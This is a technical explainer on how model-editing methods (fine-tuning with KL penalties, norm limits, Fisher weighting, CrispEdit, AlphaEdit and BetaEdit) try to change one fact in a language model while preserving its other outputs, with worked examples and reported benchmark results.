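# KL-Divergence and Locality Penalties in Gradient-Based Model Editing

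## What a model edit is and what locality asks for

Model editing techniques aim to change one thing a trained language model outputs, such as the name of an office-holder, while leaving the rest of its behavior alone. Developers want this because facts go out of date, models get some facts wrong from the start, and retraining a large model to fix one answer is usually too expensive. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019 that might still favor Theresa May over Boris Johnson, who was prime minister when the paper came out, as the answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?"

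### How a gradient changes an answer, and other answers with it

A language model is a neural network whose weights, often billions of numbers, determine how it continues a text. It takes in the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. To produce an answer, software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An edit can therefore shift the distribution without changing the words of the answer.

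Gradient-based editing starts from a loss, usually −log p(y | x), where x is the prompt and y is the desired answer. The loss is small when the model gives y a high probability. Its gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, so a small step against the gradient makes y more likely. Fine-tuning repeats this step, and the simplest way to edit a model is to fine-tune it on the one corrected example.

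The difficulty is that the same weights serve every prompt. Take one small step of size η that raises the log probability of the new answer yₑ on the prompt xₑ. To first order, the log probability of some other answer y′ on some other prompt x′ changes by

Δ log p(y′ | x′) ≈ η · ⟨∇ log p(y′ | x′), ∇ log p(yₑ | xₑ)⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product of the two gradients over all the weights. If the gradients point in similar directions, the other answer becomes likelier, and if they point in opposite directions it becomes less likely. It stays put only if they are perpendicular. The analysis in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) starts from this one-step interaction. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, splits it into three factors: the gap between the current output and the training target, the degree to which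 the two prompts' raw output scores depend on the same weights, and a conversion from raw scores to log probabilities. The overlap in weights determines whether an edit about Downing Street reaches a question about football.

In practice the overlap can be large. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, fine-tuned all layers of a small question-answering model, BART, on one revised answer at a time. Every edit succeeded, but the edited models kept only 67.55% of the original model's answers to other questions. When only the first layer was fine-tuned, they kept 91.43%, so a single correction still changed about 8.6% of the other answers.

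The spillover can also be odd. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one per experiment. One text linked the feeling of joy to the color vermilion. After training on it, the model gave vermilion as a color for polluted water, sand and human skin. The effect was much weaker, but still present, on prompts about other themes, such as countries or jobs. Leakage was also predictable from the key word's probability before training. The word tended to leak if that probability was below about one in a thousand, and mostly did not if it was higher. This is a problem for editing because many edits are meant to install answers that had a low probability in the original model.

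Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, blame the way editing researchers have used fine-tuning rather than fine-tuning itself. The usual practice is to train on each edit until the model reproduces it and only then move to the next. They instead cycled repeatedly through a set of 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as ordinary training does. With one common fine-tuning method, the share of edits that held rose from 75.3% to 99.7%, and the average score on general-capability tests rose from 28.3 to 39.3. Training on several edits in each step further limited the remaining damage to general capabilities. This is good evidence that much of the reported failure over long runs of edits comes from the training schedule. The schedule explains less about the BART result, where there were no earlier edits to overwrite and training stopped as soon as the answer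 changed.

### Scope, reliability, generality and locality

The original model is the model before the weight change, and the edited model is the one after it. The edit input is the prompt whose answer the edit is meant to change, here "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", and the edit target is the new answer, "Boris Johnson".

The change should not stop at that exact wording. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, define the edit scope as the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects. It includes rephrasings, and it also includes questions whose answers follow from the new fact. Everything else is out of scope. For the prime minister example (with the facts of 2021) the sorting looks like this:

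| Input | Place | What the edited model should output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is the prime minister of the UK? | edit input | Boris Johnson |
| Who is the UK PM? | in scope, rephrasing | Boris Johnson |
| True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM | in scope, consequence | False |
| What team does Messi play for? | out of scope | whatever the original model output |

Reliability requires the edited model to give the edit target on the edit input. Generality requires it to give the new answer on rephrasings of that input too. Locality requires it to behave like the original model on out-of-scope inputs. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) lists "efficacy", "paraphrase" and "specificity" as other names for reliability, generality and locality. A locality input is an out-of-scope input on which someone compares the edited and original models,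 during training or testing.

Generality and locality conflict near the edge of an edit's scope. In the 2021 paper, Mitchell and colleagues report that a small model edited to name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico also named him as vice president. The two questions differ by one word, so an edit that carries over well to rephrasings of the first can easily affect the second too. Testing locality only with unrelated questions, such as one about Messi, would not have exposed this error.

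Locality measures how well an edit preserves the model's other behavior, whether or not that behavior is accurate. If the original model gave the wrong team for Messi, a perfectly local edit leaves the wrong team in place. De Cao and colleagues give a practical reason for this. A company may have tested and analyzed a deployed model's predictions at length, and other software may depend on its probabilities, so an unplanned change is undesirable even when it is an improvement. Comparing the edited model with an answer key also confuses the edit's effects with the original model's errors. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, put 2,000 locality questions from a standard test set to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and only about 33% of its responses agreed with the answer key. On the other two thirds, a mismatch with the key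 after an edit doesn't show whether the edit changed anything. They therefore define locality as the similarity between the model's behavior before and after the edit, without using a key.

### Measuring the change with KL divergence

To turn "behaves like the original" into a number, one needs a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For an original distribution p and an edited distribution q over the same possible outputs c,

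KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(c) · ln( p(c) / q(c) )

It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three answers to the Messi question are possible and that each is a single token. An edit about the prime minister then flattens the distribution:

| Answer | Original p | Edited q | p · ln(p/q) |
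| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barcelona | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.365 |
| PSG | 0.09 | 0.30 | −0.108 |
| Juventus | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.023 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.234 |

So KL(p ‖ q) is 0.234 nats. The sum is never negative, even though individual terms can be. A divergence of 0.234 nats means that answers drawn from the original model are, on geometric average, less probable under the edited model by a factor of e^0.234, or about 1.26.

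KL divergence is not symmetric, because the distribution written first supplies the weights in the average. Swapping the two models gives KL(q ‖ p) = 0.60 · ln(0.60/0.90) + 0.30 · ln(0.30/0.09) + 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.01) = −0.243 + 0.361 + 0.230 = 0.348 nats. With the original model first, an answer that model rarely gave adds little to the sum directly, even if the edit makes it ten times likelier, as it did for Juventus here.

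Barcelona is the top answer in both columns, so checking only the top answer would show no change, even though the probability of any other answer has risen from one in ten to four in ten. De Cao and colleagues point out the same effect in a fact-checking model that outputs either true or false, where the probability can change substantially without changing the verdict.

An edit can also change the model's top answer while the KL divergence stays small, though this case gets less attention. If the original model gives three answers probabilities of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the edited model gives them 0.34, 0.36 and 0.30, the KL divergence is only about 0.001 nats. In De Cao and colleagues' fact-checking experiments, the flips that remained under their KL-based method were concentrated where the original model was uncertain. A low KL divergence therefore limits how far the distribution has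 moved, but it does not guarantee the same answer when the top probabilities are close.

In their 2021 paper, Mitchell and colleagues define an editor as local if KL(original ‖ edited), averaged over randomly sampled unrelated inputs, is small. The paper also introduces MEND, an editor network whose training loss includes that average.

### The test sets, and what they leave out

Two test sets recur in the literature. zsRE, short for Zero-Shot Relation Extraction, consists of questions about entities, with rephrasings that test generality. In one record, the edit changes the answer to "Which continent is Mount Andrews on?", and the locality input is a question about which fictional work Dennis Rickman belongs to. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced CounterFact, which has 21,919 records. Each record has a false statement that the model is to adopt, rephrased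 prompts, and prompts about neighboring subjects, for which the old answer is true and should not change.

How local an edit looks depends heavily on whether it is tested on zsRE or CounterFact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* includes results on both sets for plain fine-tuning of one layer of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On zsRE, accuracy on the unrelated question fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. On CounterFact, the share of neighboring prompts on which the old answer remained more likely than the edit target fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. For the larger GPT-J, that share fell from 83.0% to 10.3%. The unrelated zsRE questions cover such a wide range of facts that few are close to the edited fact, where most of the damage occurs.

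zsRE and CounterFact contain only facts, but chat models also learn behaviors. One of the most important is refusal, the trained habit of declining harmful requests, such as a request for instructions to build a bomb. An edit about the prime minister should leave refusals unchanged, so they are out of scope, just as the Messi question is. Neither dataset contains harmful requests, so an editor could score perfectly on both even if the edited model no longer refuses them.

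Refusals may be easy to disrupt. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that the first generated token largely determines whether a response is safe, because each later token depends on the ones before it. If so, shifting the distribution at a single position, from the start of an apology to the start of a helpful reply, could change the whole response.

A locality penalty, a loss term that grows as the edited model departs from the original on locality inputs, has the same gap. Ideally it would cover every out-of-scope input, but no one can list them all. De Cao and colleagues state that they approximate "all other predictions" with a finite data set, and every other method that computes such a penalty has to do something similar. The penalty acts directly only on the sampled inputs, and it protects the model's behavior on other inputs only to the extent that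 this behavior depends on the weights in the same way. The central question about locality penalties is what happens to the model's behavior, above all its refusals, on inputs that nobody sampled.

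## Constraining the weights or constraining the outputs

A locality penalty requires choosing a sample of inputs and running the model on it repeatedly during training. Limiting how far the weights move requires neither step, but it only works if small changes in the weights reliably produce small changes in the outputs.

### Limiting how far the weights move

Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, started from a constraint on the model's performance and then swapped it for one on the weights. Ideally, they would solve

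minimize L_edit(θ) subject to L_other(θ) − L_other(θ₀) ≤ δ

where θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ for the edited ones, L_edit for the average loss on the new facts, L_other for the average loss on all the facts that should stay the same, and δ for a small tolerance. This is looser than a limit on KL divergence. A large rise in loss on one fact can cancel against falls on others, whereas KL divergences are never negative and so can't cancel.

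Enforcing this constraint means running the model on every training example for the unchanged facts. T-REx, the larger of the two data sets they used, has about 1.28 million training examples covering 34,039 facts from Wikipedia. Zhu and colleagues considered this too expensive. They assumed instead that the loss changes little when the weights change little, and solved

minimize L_edit(θ) subject to ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ δ

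where δ is now a distance between weights. They tried two ways of measuring that distance. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it limits the total movement. The L∞ norm is the largest change in any single weight, so it lets every weight move by up to δ. The L∞ norm gave more stable results.

They used projected gradient descent to stay within the limit. In each round, they took an ordinary optimizer step on the edit loss and then moved the weights to the nearest point that satisfies the limit. With the L∞ norm, the projection clips each weight's change to at most δ in either direction. If δ is 0.004 and the optimizer moves a weight from 0.120 to 0.127, the projection puts it back to 0.124. With the L2 norm, the projection shrinks the whole change by a common factor until its length is δ.

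The choice of δ matters a great deal. The table shows the results of training only the first block of layers in BERT-Base, a 110-million-parameter model that fills in masked words, to change 32 T-REx facts. Before the edits, the model got 28.85% of all the facts right.

| Limit δ on each weight | Accuracy on the 32 changed facts | Accuracy on the other facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 15.63% | 27.78% |
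| 0.002 | 58.13% | 23.51% |
| 0.004 | 71.25% | 17.69% |

Zhu and colleagues picked the δ with the highest average of the two accuracies, in this case 0.004. That rule gives 32 edited facts as much weight as about 34,000 others, so it favors a loose limit. At 0.004 the model had lost more than a third of its accuracy on the other facts, so a developer who cares about side effects would probably choose a tighter limit.

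The constraint looks better on a model that is already accurate on the facts. After fine-tuning on the original T-REx facts, BERT-Base had an accuracy of 50.50%. Training its last block on 32 changed facts without the constraint gave 82.50% accuracy on those facts and 1.12% on the rest. With the best constraint setting, the figures were 77.84% and 43.40%. This approach, called constrained fine-tuning, prevented most of the accuracy loss on the unchanged facts but lowered edit accuracy by about five points.

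They also found that training a single block worked better than training the whole model. For this model, the best block was the last one for 32 edits and the first one for larger numbers of edits. The damage also grew with the number of edits. With 512 changed facts, training the first block gave 72.85% accuracy on the changed facts but only 21.06% on the unchanged ones. When they mixed unchanged facts into each training batch, accuracy on the unchanged facts was slightly lower, at 18.51%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance, since training went through the changed facts ten times but covered only about a tenth of the unchanged examples.

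Their experiments on zsRE, with up to 2,048 changed facts, showed the same shift from the last block to the first. De Cao and colleagues later ran the method on zsRE with BART, making one edit at a time. Compared with plain fine-tuning, limiting the change in all layers raised the share of other answers that stayed the same from 67.55% to 95.56%, but lowered the share of successful edits from 100% to 80.65%.

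### Does a small weight change mean a small output change?

De Cao and colleagues object to weight limits because neural networks are highly nonlinear, so a tiny change to the weights can alter the output on many inputs. They tested this with KnowledgeEditor, an editor network that turns an edit request into a weight change. They trained one version with an L2 limit on the weight change and another with a limit on the KL divergence between the original and edited models' outputs on other inputs. The table gives their results for a BERT model that labels claims as true or false, alongside fine-tuning with and without Zhu and colleagues' L∞ limit.

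| Method | Successful edits | Other predictions kept | Rephrasings that also changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editor network, L2 limit | 99.10% | 45.10% | 99.01% |
| Editor network, KL limit | 98.80% | 98.14% | 82.69% |
| Fine-tuning all layers, no limit | 100% | 86.95% | 95.58% |
| Fine-tuning all layers, L∞ limit | 100% | 94.07% | 83.30% |
| Fine-tuning first layer, no limit | 100% | 99.44% | 42.24% |
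| Fine-tuning first layer, L∞ limit | 100% | 99.44% | 40.30% |

Limiting the L2 norm was clearly not enough for this kind of editor. The editor network trained with that limit kept only 45.10% of the other predictions, and since there are only two possible verdicts, a typical edit flipped more than half of them. The gap between the two editor networks was similar on zsRE questions, where the L2 limit preserved 46.66% of the other predictions and the KL limit preserved 98.73%.

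But the two versions differed in their training inputs as well as in their measure of distance. The KL version's training loss included other inputs besides the edit, while the L2 version's did not. The L2 version could therefore have learned a small, crude weight change that flips most verdicts. The 99.01% on rephrasings would fit with that, since a model that flips nearly every verdict also flips those on rephrasings.

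The fine-tuning results also give little support to the idea that weight limits fail in general. Fine-tuning all layers with an L∞ limit kept 94.07% of other predictions, about four points less than the KL-trained editor, but it did about as well on rephrasings and used no locality inputs. When only the first layer was trained, the limit made almost no difference, so the high locality and poor generality there come from restricting training to that layer. The case for KL is stronger on zsRE, where the KL-trained editor beat norm-limited fine-tuning of all layers on both edits (94.65% against 80.65%) and other answers kept (98.73% against 95.56%).

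### KL divergence as a weighted distance

For small changes, a KL penalty is itself a limit on how far the weights move, with a different way of measuring the distance. Write d for the weight change θ − θ₀. On one input x, the KL divergence from the original to the edited model is the average of

log p(y | x; θ₀) − log p(y | x; θ₀ + d)

over answers y drawn from the original model. *FAdam* (2024), a paper on optimizers, goes through the expansion of this quantity in powers of d:

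1. The constant term is zero, because with d = 0 the two models are the same.
2. The term proportional to d is zero too. The probabilities always add up to one, so the gains and losses in log probability cancel to first order once each answer is weighted by its probability.
3. The first term that survives is ½ dᵀFd, where F is the Fisher matrix, the average of ∇log p · (∇log p)ᵀ over those same answers.

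Averaging F over the locality inputs gives

average KL ≈ ½ dᵀFd = ½ · average of ⟨∇ log p(y | x), d⟩²

The bracket on the right is the first-order spillover from the earlier formula, so a KL penalty on a small edit is half the squared spillover, averaged over the sampled inputs and the answers the original model would give to them.

Suppose a model has two weights and F is diagonal, with entries 100 and 0.01. Moving the first weight by 0.1 gives an approximate KL divergence of ½ · 100 · 0.1² = 0.5 nats, while moving the second by the same amount gives 0.00005 nats. The two moves have the same L2 and L∞ norms, so a limit on either norm tight enough to protect the outputs from the first move would also block the second, which barely changes the outputs on these inputs.

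The approximation holds only for small changes. *An information upper bound for probability sensitivity* (2022) notes that swapping the two distributions gives the same quadratic form. But for the flattened Messi answers in the earlier example, the KL divergence was 0.234 nats in one order and 0.348 in the other, so a single quadratic form can't be accurate for both.

The other difficulty is that F has a row and a column for every weight, so it is too large to compute for a model with billions of weights. Zhu and colleagues tried a rough version in 2020, estimating the Fisher matrix in batches of 128 examples, and it did no better than their L∞ limit. This may reflect a flaw in the estimate more than in the idea. Averaging the gradients over a batch before squaring them lets gradients that point in opposite directions cancel, which can make a sensitive weight look safe to change.

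*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by squaring the gradient for each example separately. It keeps only the diagonal of F, one number per weight, and estimates it from 1,000 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The method then penalizes each weight's squared change in proportion to that number. In a run of CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it scored 75.68% on neighboring facts, compared with 73.25% for AlphaEdit, which had the highest edit success of the earlier methods tested. Edit success was above 99% for both. Weighting the distance therefore gave a modest gain, at least with a diagonal estimate.

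This estimate also uses the answers in the data, whereas the exact Fisher matrix uses answers sampled from the model. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) justifies the substitution by arguing that the two agree when the model's distribution matches the data. In practice, the match is only approximate.

The sample alone determines how much weight this distance gives each direction in the model's weight space. If moving along a direction doesn't change the predictions on any sampled input, that direction has zero weight, and moving along it adds no penalty to second order. There are bound to be many such directions, because one prediction over a vocabulary of V tokens can give non-zero weight to at most V − 1 independent directions. With 100 sampled predictions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that makes at most about 10 million directions, in a model that may have 8 billion.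 An editor can use the zero-weight directions to make changes, but some of them may affect predictions on inputs outside the sample, such as harmful requests that the model ought to refuse.

### CrispEdit: editing only where the curvature is low

Some editing methods confine each update to the free directions by removing the part that would change the outputs on the sampled inputs. They do this instead of adding a penalty and trading it off against the edit loss.

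*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) starts from nearly the same problem as Zhu and colleagues, which is to minimize the edit loss while keeping the loss on a set of "capability data" close to its original value. Near a minimum of the capability loss, a weight change d raises that loss by approximately ½dᵀHd, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In large networks most directions are nearly flat, so an editor can move the weights along them without raising the loss much.

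Language models are generally not at a minimum of this loss, though, because developers stop training earlier and the capability data only stand in for the original training data. Ikram and colleagues therefore replace the difference in loss with a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the part of the difference that is linear in the model's outputs. For the usual language-model loss, computed from the raw scores of the possible tokens, the terms involving the correct answer cancel, leaving exactly KL(original ‖ edited). The corresponding curvature matrix, the Gauss–Newton Hessian, then equals the Fisher matrix. So although CrispEdit starts from a limit on lost capability, it ends up constraining the KL divergence on the capability data.

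Ikram and colleagues make this feasible by estimating the curvature with K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). For a layer that multiplies its input activations a by a weight matrix, K-FAC replaces the full Fisher matrix with two much smaller matrices, A and S. A is the average of aaᵀ, and S is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. One of the edited matrices in Llama-3-8B has about 59 million weights, so its full Fisher matrix would have more than 10¹⁵ entries, while A and S together have about 220 million.

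The procedure is then as follows:

1. Run the original model on the capability data and compute A and S for each layer that the edit will change.
2. Find the eigenvectors of A and S. Each pair, one from A and one from S, defines a direction in which the layer's weights can move, and the product of the two eigenvalues estimates the curvature in that direction.
3. Block the steepest directions until the blocked ones account for a chosen share γ of the total curvature.
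4. Fine-tune on the edits, removing the blocked components from the gradient at every step.

The first three steps happen once, and later edits can reuse the result. In a small experiment with an image classifier, where computing the exact Hessian was possible, K-FAC preserved performance on the old task almost as well as the exact Hessian did. Blocking directions based only on the input activations worked worse.

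The main experiments used 10,000 samples of Wikipedia text as capability data, blocked directions in five layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and made 3,000 edits at once. The edited model generated its answers freely, and another language model graded them. The table shows the zsRE results. GSM8K contains school math problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions.

| Model or method | Reliability | Generality | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
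| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.1 | 1.7 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 73.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 46.8 | 43.1 | 69.3 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 60.6 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 76.0 |

CrispEdit does better than both alternatives in every column. It also took about four minutes with the curvature already computed, while AlphaEdit took more than seven hours. Each capability score comes from 200 questions, so differences of three or four points could easily be noise; the drops for the other two methods are much larger. However, the best γ varied by data set, and the reported zsRE run used γ = 0.7, which gave the highest reliability. With γ = 0.9, reliability was 71.2, about level with AlphaEdit, though the capability scores were still intact.

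A small amount of capability data was enough to protect these scores. With γ = 0.9, GSM8K after the edits was 57.5 with 10 samples and 74.0 with 50, and going up to 100,000 brought no further improvement. The samples were Wikipedia passages, which probably protect math ability because any fluent text uses much of the same machinery in the model. This doesn't show that 50 passages protect everything else the model can do.

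Results in the same paper suggest that they don't. When Ikram and colleagues tested neighboring facts on CounterFact, the original model scored 89.4%, compared with 47.9% after plain fine-tuning and 55.2% after CrispEdit, so the projection recovered only about 7 of the 41 points lost. AlphaEdit scored 69.1%, with somewhat weaker edits. CrispEdit's small gain would make sense if random Wikipedia text seldom touches the facts closest to an edit. But AlphaEdit also draws its protected facts from Wikipedia and did better, so the choice of blocked directions must matter too.

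On the smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, 3,000 zsRE edits left the GSM8K score unchanged but lowered IFEval from 48.3 to 32.8. Ikram and colleagues describe the method as reasonably robust to γ, but setting γ to 0.5 on CounterFact reduced Llama's GSM8K score from 73.5 to 43.5. A projection therefore still needs tuning, much like Zhu and colleagues' δ.

### AlphaEdit's null space, and how it leaks

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter condition. It treats the edited layer as a memory that turns an input vector, or key, into an output vector. If a weight change Δ satisfies Δk = 0 for the key k of some fact, the layer's output for that key stays exactly the same, and so does everything the model computes from that output. *AlphaEdit* calls the set of changes that satisfy this condition for every protected key the null space. It estimates the protected keys from 100,000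 Wikipedia facts and projects each edit into their null space.

Ikram and colleagues prove that any change in this exact null space also has zero curvature in their sense, but a change with zero curvature need not lie in the null space. A change can alter a layer's output without affecting the model's final prediction, and AlphaEdit's condition rules out such changes too. The projection can also remove part of the edit itself. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that an edit loses strength if its key overlaps heavily with the protected keys.

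In practice there is a more basic problem, which is that the exact null space is usually empty apart from Δ = 0. With so many facts, the protected keys point at least slightly in every direction. Fang and colleagues therefore compute the eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ, where the columns of K₀ are the protected keys, and treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue is below 0.01. The total squared change in the layer's outputs for the protected keys is

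‖ΔK₀‖² = Σ λᵢ ‖Δuᵢ‖²

where uᵢ are the eigenvectors and λᵢ their eigenvalues. This is another weighted distance, and the cutoff amounts to rounding its small weights down to zero. The error from rounding is harmless if the edit is short, but nothing in the projection itself keeps the edit short.

*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) measured the consequences as knowledge leakage, ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖, where W is the layer's original weight matrix and V₀ holds its original outputs for the protected keys. (The paper abbreviates this as KL, but it is unrelated to KL divergence.) With an exact null space, leakage would be zero after any number of edits. When 2,000 CounterFact edits were applied to Llama-3-8B one after another, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing. It was often higher than that of MEMIT, an older method that has no projection and instead penalizes changes to the outputs for the protected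 keys.

Yang, Fu and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion in a different way. They found that AlphaEdit's default projection matrix is close to the identity and leaves most updates almost unchanged, because only a few dozen directions had eigenvalues above the cutoff. When they switched the projection off and kept everything else, the scores for edit success, generality and neighboring facts hardly changed. The scores depended much more on an ordinary L2 penalty on the size of the update, which Fang and colleagues had included to make the calculation stable. With a very weak penalty, all three scores collapsed. Blocking more directions improved the scores on neighboring facts, but edit success fell sharply.

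With the default settings, much of AlphaEdit's locality seems to come from limiting the size of the weight change, as Zhu and colleagues did in 2020, rather than from the null-space geometry it is known for. This counts against any general claim that norm limits don't work, though AlphaEdit applies its penalty only to a few chosen matrices and adds another for changes to earlier edits.

In BetaEdit, Liu, Liu and Li restore the penalty that AlphaEdit removed. The method keeps the projection but also penalizes any remaining change on the protected keys, and every 1,000 edits it recomputes the projection to cover earlier edits as well. After 5,000 single CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, 89.0% of the edits tested still worked, compared with none for AlphaEdit. MEMIT, with a penalty that also covered earlier edits, reached 87.1%, so up to that point a penalty without any projection did nearly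 as well.

The difference was much clearer at 10,000 edits, when BetaEdit still had 73.2% of edits in place and both AlphaEdit and MEMIT had 0%. The collapse depends on the model, since AlphaEdit retained 82.6% on GPT-J. Even BetaEdit damaged Llama's other knowledge. The share of neighboring facts for which the correct answer was the model's top choice fell from 21.8% before the edits to 10.2% after.

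## Adding a KL penalty to fine-tuning

The most direct way to constrain a model's outputs is to measure during fine-tuning how far they have moved, and to add that to the loss. The edited weights θ then minimize

−log p_θ(yₑ | xₑ) + λ · average over x_loc of KL( p₀(· | x_loc) ‖ p_θ(· | x_loc) )

where p₀ is the original model, p_θ the edited one, x_loc a locality input, and λ a coefficient that sets the price of departing from the original model. The first term is the edit loss and the second is the locality penalty.

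At each training step, the software runs the edited model on the edit and on one or more locality inputs, and runs a copy of the original model on the same locality inputs. It then adjusts the edited weights to lower the sum of the edit loss and the KL penalty. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) notes that the gradient of the penalty with respect to a token's raw score is the token's edited probability minus its original probability. In the earlier Messi example, this gives −0.30 for Barcelona, +0.21 for PSG and +0.09 for Juventus. A step against this gradient therefore raises Barcelona's score and lowers the other two.

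The penalty's gradient is zero while the edited and original models are identical, so the first step is the same as in plain fine-tuning. The penalty can pull the model back only after it has moved, which leaves little time for correction if an edit takes just a few steps.

### The direction of the divergence

Most later work on editing follows Mitchell and colleagues in using KL(original ‖ edited), which grows mainly when the edited model stops giving answers that the original gave often. The reverse, KL(edited ‖ original), grows mainly when the edited model starts giving answers that the original almost never gave.

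An edit that leaks into other prompts causes the second kind of change. Suppose an edit raises the probability of "Boris Johnson" on an unrelated prompt from one in a million to one in ten, and the probabilities of all other answers shrink in proportion. KL(original ‖ edited) is then about 0.11 nats, while KL(edited ‖ original) is about 1.06. The usual order, KL(original ‖ edited), penalizes this leak about a tenth as much as the reverse.

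A KL penalty with the original model first is better at repairing damage. Suppose the original model gave each of two answers a probability of 0.5, and the edited model gives one of them only 0.001. With the original model first, the gradient on that answer's raw score is 0.001 − 0.5 = −0.499. In the other order, the gradient includes the edited model's probability for that answer as a factor, so it is only about −0.007, or about 70 times weaker.

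*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the two orders of the KL divergence when it is used to teach new material rather than to protect old behavior. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned by matching a teacher's output distribution. On news facts it did not know beforehand, it reached 38% accuracy with the teacher first in the divergence and 11% with the order reversed. On tool use, which it could already partly do, the gap was smaller, at 66.30% against 55.67%.

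According to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), reinforcement learning from human feedback normally puts the tuned model first in the KL divergence, the opposite of the order used in editing. That order requires averaging over text from the tuned model, which this kind of training generates anyway. Putting the original model first requires only text from the original model, which a developer can generate once and reuse.

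The reference model also has to stay fixed. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, always measure change from the original model, because measuring from the current weights would shift the reference during training. Many small steps could then each look harmless but add up to a large change.

### A fixed coefficient or a limit

It is hard to predict how much a given λ will let the outputs change. In the fine-tuning baseline of the MEND paper, Mitchell and colleagues put the coefficient on the edit loss instead of the KL penalty and set it to 0.01 for most models, which is equivalent to λ = 100. GPT-J needed 0.001, or λ = 1,000.

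The alternative is to set a limit δ on the average KL divergence and minimize the edit loss within it, which is how Yuan and colleagues state the problem. Here δ is in nats and has the same meaning for every model. A common way to enforce such a limit is to treat λ as a multiplier and update it during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (KL − δ))

The coefficient rises while the divergence is above the limit and falls while it is below. De Cao and colleagues' editor network, with its limit on the KL divergence, is a method of this kind.

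For small changes, a KL penalty with a fixed coefficient λ and a limit on the KL divergence move the weights in the same direction. Write g for the gradient of the edit loss and F for the Fisher matrix on the locality inputs. Yuan and colleagues show that the best weight change within the limit is proportional to −F⁻¹g. With a fixed coefficient, the weight change is −F⁻¹g/λ and the divergence is about gᵀF⁻¹g/(2λ²). Doubling λ therefore cuts the divergence to a quarter, but at the same λ an edit with twice the gradient produces four times the divergence, whereas a limit caps both edits at the same divergence.

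These formulas assume that F gives some weight to every direction. It gives no weight to many directions, and neither a high λ nor a tight δ limits how far the parameters move along them. Both versions also control only the average KL divergence across locality inputs. An average of 0.01 nats over 100 inputs could mean that one input has a divergence of 1 nat and the other 99 have none.

### Which tokens to compare

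For whole answers, the KL divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the answers that the original model would generate. Calculating it exactly means covering every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ answers of ten tokens. The exact calculation is therefore practical only for tasks with few possible answers, such as fact-checking with two verdicts.

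In an appendix, Mitchell and colleagues approximate it with the answer in the data set. For a locality question with an n-token answer y₁…yₙ, they compute

KL ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ KL( p₀(· | x_loc, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ‖ p_θ(· | x_loc, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) )

For the zsRE question about Dennis Rickman, this means comparing the two models' full next-token distributions at each token of "EastEnders", with the earlier tokens already filled in. For passages of ordinary text, it means comparing them at every token of the passage.

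Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that sampling answers from the model would be more principled. They defend the shortcut by arguing that their locality inputs come from the model's own training data, so its answers should resemble those in the data set. That defense is weaker for a chat model like Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose answers matched the answer key on only a third of the locality questions in Liu, Xu and colleagues' test. The comparison at the first answer token is still sound because only the question comes before it, but later comparisons follow words that the original model may never have produced.

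Shi and colleagues instead had the original model answer each prompt once, then compared the two models' predictions on those saved answers. They were teaching models thousands of new facts, and measured the average drop in score across five tests of general ability. In a version that trained on the saved tokens with ordinary cross-entropy, the drop was 3.1 points with the model's own answers and 7.5 with the data set's answers to the same prompts. Matching the full distributions worked about as well as training on the sampled tokens, as theory would predict, because a token sampled from the original model gives the same gradient on average, but with more noise.

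Averaging over positions can also hide a large local change. The original models' answers in that study were about 340 tokens long. A shift of 2 nats at the first token adds only about 0.006 nats to the average, even though it could change the rest of the answer.

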